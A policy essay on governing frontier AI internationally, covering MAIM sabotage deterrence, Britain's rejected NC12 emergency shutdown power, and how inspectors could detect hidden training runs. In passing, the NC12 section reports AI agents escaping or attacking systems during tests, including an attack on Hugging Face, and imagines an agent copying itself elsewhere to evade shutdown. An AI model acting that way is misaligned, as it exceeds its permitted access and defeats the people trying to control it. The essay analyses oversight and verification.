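The less worried government also determines how fast both move. If one leader puts the chance of an accident at 20% and the other thinks the danger is a hoax, the second will race, and the first will race in response despite preferring that neither did. Persuading one government is therefore not enough, and may achieve very little if that government was already the more worried of the two.

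### Threatening each other's data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it, because militaries want the abilities that a pause would forbid. As an alternative, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which doesn't rely on fear of an accident to hold anyone back. It is named after mutual assured destruction, which has helped keep nuclear powers from attacking each other.

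A state that races for AI dominance endangers its rivals because it could lose control of its AI, which would harm everyone, or keep control and impose its will on those rivals. They therefore have good reason to disable the project before it is complete, and a state that expects this has little reason to begin.

Rivals would start by spying on the developer, perhaps through a flaw in its workplace chat software. They could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that didn't work, they could openly use cyberweapons against a data centre's cooling system or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the great powers are already in this position, whether or not they realise it.

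MAIM will remain stable only if several conditions hold. Data centres must stay vulnerable. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, but even rumours of such a plan could alarm a rival. The paper therefore recommends formal understandings not to try, like the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Each side must also know which actions will provoke which response, and be able to tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs chatbots. States should build data centres far from cities in case of attack, and keep advanced chips away from groups that threats wouldn't deter.

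The payoff table shows why this could work. With a 10% chance of losing control, racing alone has an expected payoff of 16. If sabotage left the racing state at −20 because of its wasted investment, a 45% chance of sabotage would be enough to make the expected payoff negative. The rival's expected payoff is −74 if it does nothing. It would do better to stop the project even at a one-in-three risk of starting a war as bad as losing control, for an expected payoff of about −67. That makes the threat believable, but both governments could act rationally and still run an appalling risk of war.

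History gives reason to doubt that states would carry out the threat. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which is meant to stop a country from using a weapon, MAIM has to stop it from building one, and great powers have been reluctant to attack each other's weapons programmes. American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. There is also no obvious point at which a large training run becomes a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable.

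Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as an advantage because sabotage can pass for an ordinary bug. But a government that blames its own engineers doesn't learn that its rival is willing to act, so the sabotage delays the project without deterring the next one.

If AI research became ten times faster, a crisis could also be over before a rival had escalated from spying to open attack. A government worried about missing its chance would be tempted to strike early, on weak evidence.

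A state that can get into a rival's computers can steal the model instead of sabotaging it. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that AI companies could keep out the most capable foreign intelligence services. A government that stole the weights might decide it had caught up and keep racing with its own copy.

*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't expect the standoff to last for decades. It presents MAIM as stabilising without lengthy treaty negotiations, but hopes that fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections of their data centres. Agreeing on those inspections and on the understandings about underground construction would require a good deal of negotiation between governments that were threatening to attack each other's infrastructure.

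## Can one state enforce AI safety on its own?

In March 2026, a group of British MPs proposed giving ministers the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency (Sobel, 2026, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The government later rejected the idea, mainly because people could still build and misuse dangerous models abroad. The same objection applies to almost any rule that a single country might write for frontier AI.

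### The switch Britain turned down

ControlAI helped to draft NC12, according to lgonza and a co-author. Before issuing an order, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network was compromised, that an AI system had contributed, and that the result could be a catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and rehearse shutdowns. An operator could ask the High Court to cancel an order or award compensation.

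These safeguards are much better than those around the American export order that took two Anthropic models offline in June. But the drafting has two serious gaps. Under the clause, regulations "may" create the power, so a government that disliked it could choose not to write them. The clause also covers an AI system only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or the providers of essential services, already have access to it. A model that broke out of a British data centre during testing would probably not be covered, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

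The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June alongside dozens of other proposed changes but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that went to a vote, all of which MPs rejected before passing the bill.

Ministers gave their reasons in September, after the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the title of Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026), agreed that a national switch would do little to protect anyone. Slashdot's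 *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying the BBC's report, adds that the power was unlikely to become law because the government opposed it.

The government is right about models that run abroad. If an AI agent in a Californian data centre attacked British hospitals, a minister could disconnect the hospitals and contact the US government, but NC12 would be useless. If the same agent ran in London, a shutdown could stop the attack even if similar agents existed in California, unless the agent had already copied itself elsewhere. The London case is plausible because Sobel told MPs that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

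The government's argument is also too broad. It would imply that Britain shouldn't license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, because a foreign laboratory could leak the same pathogens.

The damage a shutdown could do is a better reason to be wary. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software firm ThoughtSpot, points out that a large organisation runs thousands of connected models and services, and that shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent. He would rather companies knew which passwords and network paths each agent could reach, and could revoke them one at a time. He adds that no shutdown power would have prevented this year's incidents, which he blames on badly configured tests and poor monitoring. That may be so, but a shutdown power is meant to end incidents that prevention has failed to stop.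 NC12 would also let a minister switch off a single AI system and leave the rest of the data centre running.

On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. It should help officials learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Officials still won't have the power to end an incident, which NC12 would have given them.

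### Developers, chips and customers

A government's power over a model depends largely on what it has inside its borders. The United States and China host the leading developers, so their governments can order a company to stop training, inspect its offices and prosecute its managers, all before a dangerous model exists. An order to a developer can also affect users everywhere, as the June export order did. A developer could try to move abroad, but it would need a willing host government and a new supply of electricity and chips. However, neither government can give orders to the other's developers.

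No single state controls the whole supply chain for AI hardware. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

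A country that controls one of those steps could cut off a reckless developer's supply of new chips anywhere in the world. It could do little about chips the developer already owned, which would keep working for years. Taiwan and the Netherlands also rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to use this power against American wishes. Countries that only host data centres have less influence. They can inspect a building or cut its power, but the customer can run its next job in another country.

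A country with neither developers nor important hardware can still close its market. This works best for a market as large as the EU's, because a company would rather write risk assessments than lose hundreds of millions of potential customers. But a company that leaves the market can continue training, and closing the market doesn't restrict models that developers use only internally. A small country that closed its market might lose useful AI and be hardly any safer.

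Britain doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. It has a fair-sized market and many data centres, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. British law could therefore bind some of the people who build frontier models, although Google could train the models in America and move the researchers there.

Britain also depends on decisions made in the United States, which can already cut off much of the AI that Britain uses. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the country's public cloud market. She cited the American order on Fable 5 as proof that a foreign government could disrupt British services. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports a similar argument for relying less on foreign technology.

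No country can enforce safety on every frontier developer. The United States comes closest, because it has the most developers and considerable influence over chip suppliers, but China has its own developers and makes some of its own chips. A rule that bound both countries would require an agreement, and each would want to check that the other was complying.

### What a large training run looks like

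The easiest AI rule to verify is probably a limit on the size of training runs, or a requirement to declare the largest ones. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations.

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. During training it might achieve 40% of that, because it spends a lot of time waiting for data. In a day it would complete

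10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations

and a run of 10^26 operations would need

10^26 / (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer can use more chips for less time or fewer chips for longer. The electricity figures below are based on about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 1,400 megawatts |
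| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |

A site with 100,000 chips uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph its construction, its substation and its cooling equipment, so another country's intelligence service would probably notice it. The service couldn't tell from the pictures what the chips were doing, because a data centre that serves chatbots looks much like any other from above.

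An inspector inside the data center could count the chips, check their serial numbers and measure how busy they were. The cables would also help distinguish training from ordinary use, because training normally needs very fast connections between thousands of chips, whereas a chatbot can run on a small group of them. But an inspector who saw only the hardware couldn't tell what the model had learned or whether it was dangerous. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In some newer methods, a model attempts huge numbers of problems and learns from its successes, and much of that work looks like answering customers.

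### Catching a hidden run

An agreement would normally start with declarations, in which each country lists its data centres, advanced chips and large training runs. A declaration isn't worth much unless inspectors can check it, but if they can, a false entry is evidence of cheating even if they never find the hidden project.

Belfield proposes a register that gives every advanced chip a unique number, followed by records of each change of owner and random audits. Random audits are surprisingly powerful. Suppose a country has registered 3 million chips and has secretly moved 100,000 of them, or one in 30, to a hidden site. Inspectors pick 100 numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that none of the 100 is missing is

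(29/30)^100 ≈ 3%

so a single inspection has about a 97% chance of exposing the diversion.

If the country hid only 10,000 chips, or one in 300, a single inspection of 100 chips would have a 28% chance of catching the run. But the table shows that the run would take nine and a half months, and nine monthly inspections of that size would have about a 95% chance of catching it. Hiding fewer chips barely helps, because the longer run gives inspectors more opportunities.

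This works only if the register is complete. A country could leave out chips it had made itself or bought from smugglers, and somebody would have to find all the chips sold before the register began. Owners would also have to hand over broken chips, because otherwise they could claim that any missing chip had broken.

A chip's response time could help to prove where it is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a trusted server receives a chip's reply within five milliseconds of sending a request, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. That is often enough to show that the chip hasn't left the country, but it doesn't show that the owner is using it lawfully.

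Belfield describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for checking whether chips are in use. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the computation itself, which makes the method easier for a secretive government to accept.

Baker and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Using several methods guards against the failure of any one. If three independent checks each had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, a cheat would have a 12.5% chance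 of escaping all three. The hardware methods need more research before a government could safely rely on them. The analysis covers work on thousands of high-end chips, so a smaller project might go undetected.

Whistleblowers can reveal what no device would detect, such as a secret plan to start training next year. A frontier project needs a large technical staff, any of whom might talk. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret nuclear plant. He then spent 18 years in prison, so an agreement that relied on whistleblowers should offer them money and asylum. Even then, engineers in a country that watches their families might stay silent.

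Intelligence services can look for what a government has left out of its declarations by following chip shipments or reading intercepted messages. But their evidence is awkward to use in public, because a country that explains how it knows about a hidden data centre may lose its source.

### Better methods make the limit leak

A fixed limit on operations weakens as developers find more efficient methods. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given ability in language models falls to roughly a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would, after two years, take 11,000 chips running for a month. After four years it would take about 1,200 chips, which use less than 2 megawatts and fit in an ordinary data centre.

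A treaty could lower its threshold every year to keep up, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection. The FRONTIER Act would be a poor model for this because officials can only raise its threshold.

A developer could also spread a run over many places. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would use about 7 megawatts apiece and attract little attention. Slow connections between sites used to make this impractical, but in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that matched ordinary training on small models while communicating 500 times less. Splitting up a run makes it much harder for satellites to spot. It is less useful against a chip register, because all 100,000 chips would still be unaccounted for.

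Belfield accepts that major advances in algorithms or distributed training would make his proposals "much less motivating". He expected the largest training runs to keep growing, perhaps to 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, using a data centre that needs 5 gigawatts. If he is right, inspectors will be able to detect the most advanced training runs, but it will become easy to secretly train a model that matches the best ones from a few years earlier. Limits on computing power are therefore better at stopping one country from racing ahead than at preventing everyone from gaining a particular dangerous ability.

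### Four designs for an agreement

Belfield's International AI Agency is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries don't divert material to weapons. The AI agency would share the benefits of AI and monitor whether domestic rules met a common standard. It would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes, starting with joint model tests and only later trialling data centre inspections.

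He would back this up with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. This would give countries a reason to join, because they need those chips to train large models or serve many users.

The third design is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models at secure sites. Belfield thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to technology companies or to one country. It would also leave fewer sites to inspect. But China might well speed up its own AI development if it saw its main rivals pooling their chips and researchers. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's last phase, when little trust might remain.

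A ban on superintelligence needs stricter controls than any of these. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips. The earlier calculation helps explain these limits. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 29,000 chip-days, so 1,000 chips could finish it in a month, but 16 chips would need five years.

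Under the agreement, inspectors would have to keep track of almost every advanced chip in the world. The agreement would also ban research that could make superintelligence easier to build, since better algorithms would undermine the limit on computing power. That ban would be the hardest part to enforce, because researchers can develop better algorithms without a data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

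| Design | Main control | Why a country would join | Hardest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA for AI | International checks on domestic rules | Shared benefits and reassurance about others | Needs countries to have domestic rules in the first place |
| NPT for AI | Chip exports only to certified countries | Access to advanced chips | Weak against countries that make their own chips |
| Allied partnership | Frontier training at shared secure sites | A share in the most capable models | Rivals may respond by racing |
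| Ban on superintelligence | Low limit on training, tracking of nearly all advanced chips | Fear that nobody could control superintelligence | Policing research as well as hardware |

### Chips are not plutonium

The nuclear comparison works well for hardware. Weapons-grade material and advanced chips are both difficult to make, and a few suppliers control important steps in their production. Most countries also want both technologies for civilian use, so suppliers can offer access in exchange for inspections.

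The comparison with nuclear weapons works less well for what the hardware produces. The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. A state can also send a model to an ally over the internet, and anyone who steals the model's weights can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Inspectors can find traces of nuclear work by wiping a cloth across a wall months after the work has stopped, but if they arrive a week after a training run, they may find the same chips serving customers.

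Under the NPT, the five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them, and the other members agreed not to get them. A chip agreement with the same structure would put the most pressure on the countries that matter least to AI safety. Brazil would have good reason to accept inspections in return for chips, but the United States designs the best chips itself, and China would rather make its own than ask permission to import them.

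Chemical weapons inspections may be a better precedent for AI inspections, because inspectors visit private factories and have to protect commercial secrets, as AI inspectors would. Belfield mentions chemical weapons inspections only briefly, although most of the chips he wants to track belong to private companies.

The nuclear record is also mixed. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its inspectors failed to uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991 because they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a bomb three years later. The IAEA can report violations to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto a response, so a similar agency for AI would have little power over the two countries that lead in the field. Still, an inspection system can be well worth having even if it misses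 some violations. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do.

Belfield expected that the institutions he proposed would take years or decades to build, and would build on steps governments had already taken. One was Biden's rule requiring American developers to report large training runs, which Trump revoked four months after Belfield's paper appeared.

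### Secrets that inspectors need to see

A government that treats AI as a national security priority will want to keep its best models secret, but verification requires letting foreign inspectors in. The White House has asked American companies to delay giving new models even to AISI, which belongs to one of America's closest allies, so it would probably be reluctant to admit inspectors from Beijing. A full list of data centres would also identify targets for any country that wanted to deter a rival by threatening sabotage.

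A smaller version of this argument came up in the June debate on the cyber bill. Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that sharing data about British networks with a hostile state was like handing over "a road map for a state-sponsored cyber-attack". MPs rejected his amendment by 246 votes to 162, according to Valerie Vaz MP. By October, Telecompaper reports, the government itself was proposing to limit information sharing to most of Europe and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. That limit makes sense for information about weaknesses in a power grid. If it also applied to reports about AI agents that escaped during tests, China couldn't learn from Britain's accidents and would have less reason to share reports of its own.

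Arms control negotiators have found ways around this problem. Under the START treaty, which took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. Shavit's challenges to chips follow the same principle, since they reveal only whether a chip is busy. Each side would still worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. To address this, inspectors could bring several identical devices and let the host choose one to install and another to take apart.

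These methods suit rules about the size of a training run. A rule about whether a model is safe is much harder to verify, because a tester has to use the model, often with its safeguards switched off, and so learns what it can do. A security-minded government could plausibly let a rival count its chips, but it is very unlikely to let a rival test its best hacking model.

Treating AI as a national security priority can help enforcement as well as hinder it, because a head of government who cares about AI can order the intelligence services to search for undeclared sites and can overrule officials who would prefer to share nothing.

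### Washington, Beijing and Manchester

Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. A Chinese statement the following day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different names may not matter, since the US government now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but negotiators who wanted to limit superintelligence in the researchers' sense would first have to agree that they were discussing it.

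An incident channel is useful even without a treaty. If American AI agents escaped from a test and started attacking Chinese power stations, Washington could quickly call Beijing to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, and perhaps how to stop it. Beijing would have no way to check that explanation, so verification would have to begin with a way to do so. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis and nine years before their first treaty to limit their nuclear arsenals.

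Britain's plan is the Manchester Compact, which Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree at the G20 summit. IBTimes UK reports that the summit will be held on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI, whose directors had warned Burnham that AI could outpace human control, will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The Prime Minister's Office says that Burnham is also offering AISI's expertise to other countries. This offer could be the most practical part of the plan, because a government with no testers of its own can't judge whether a developer's safety claims are true.

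The compact's four guardrails are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. They don't limit training or mention countries inspecting each other, so independent experts could check a company under the compact while that company's government ran a secret project.

The G20 is a sensible forum to try because the United States and China are both members, but it is a weak one. Its declarations are not binding, and it works by consensus, so either Trump or Xi could block any provision resembling an inspection. The United States also boycotted the 2025 leaders' summit in Johannesburg.

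Britain could ask for a modest promise, such as declaring every training run above 10^26 operations. American developers already have to count operations to know whether California's law applies to them, so the promise would add little work, and inspectors could later check the declarations. Chip tracking would need separate talks because Taiwan isn't a member of the G20.
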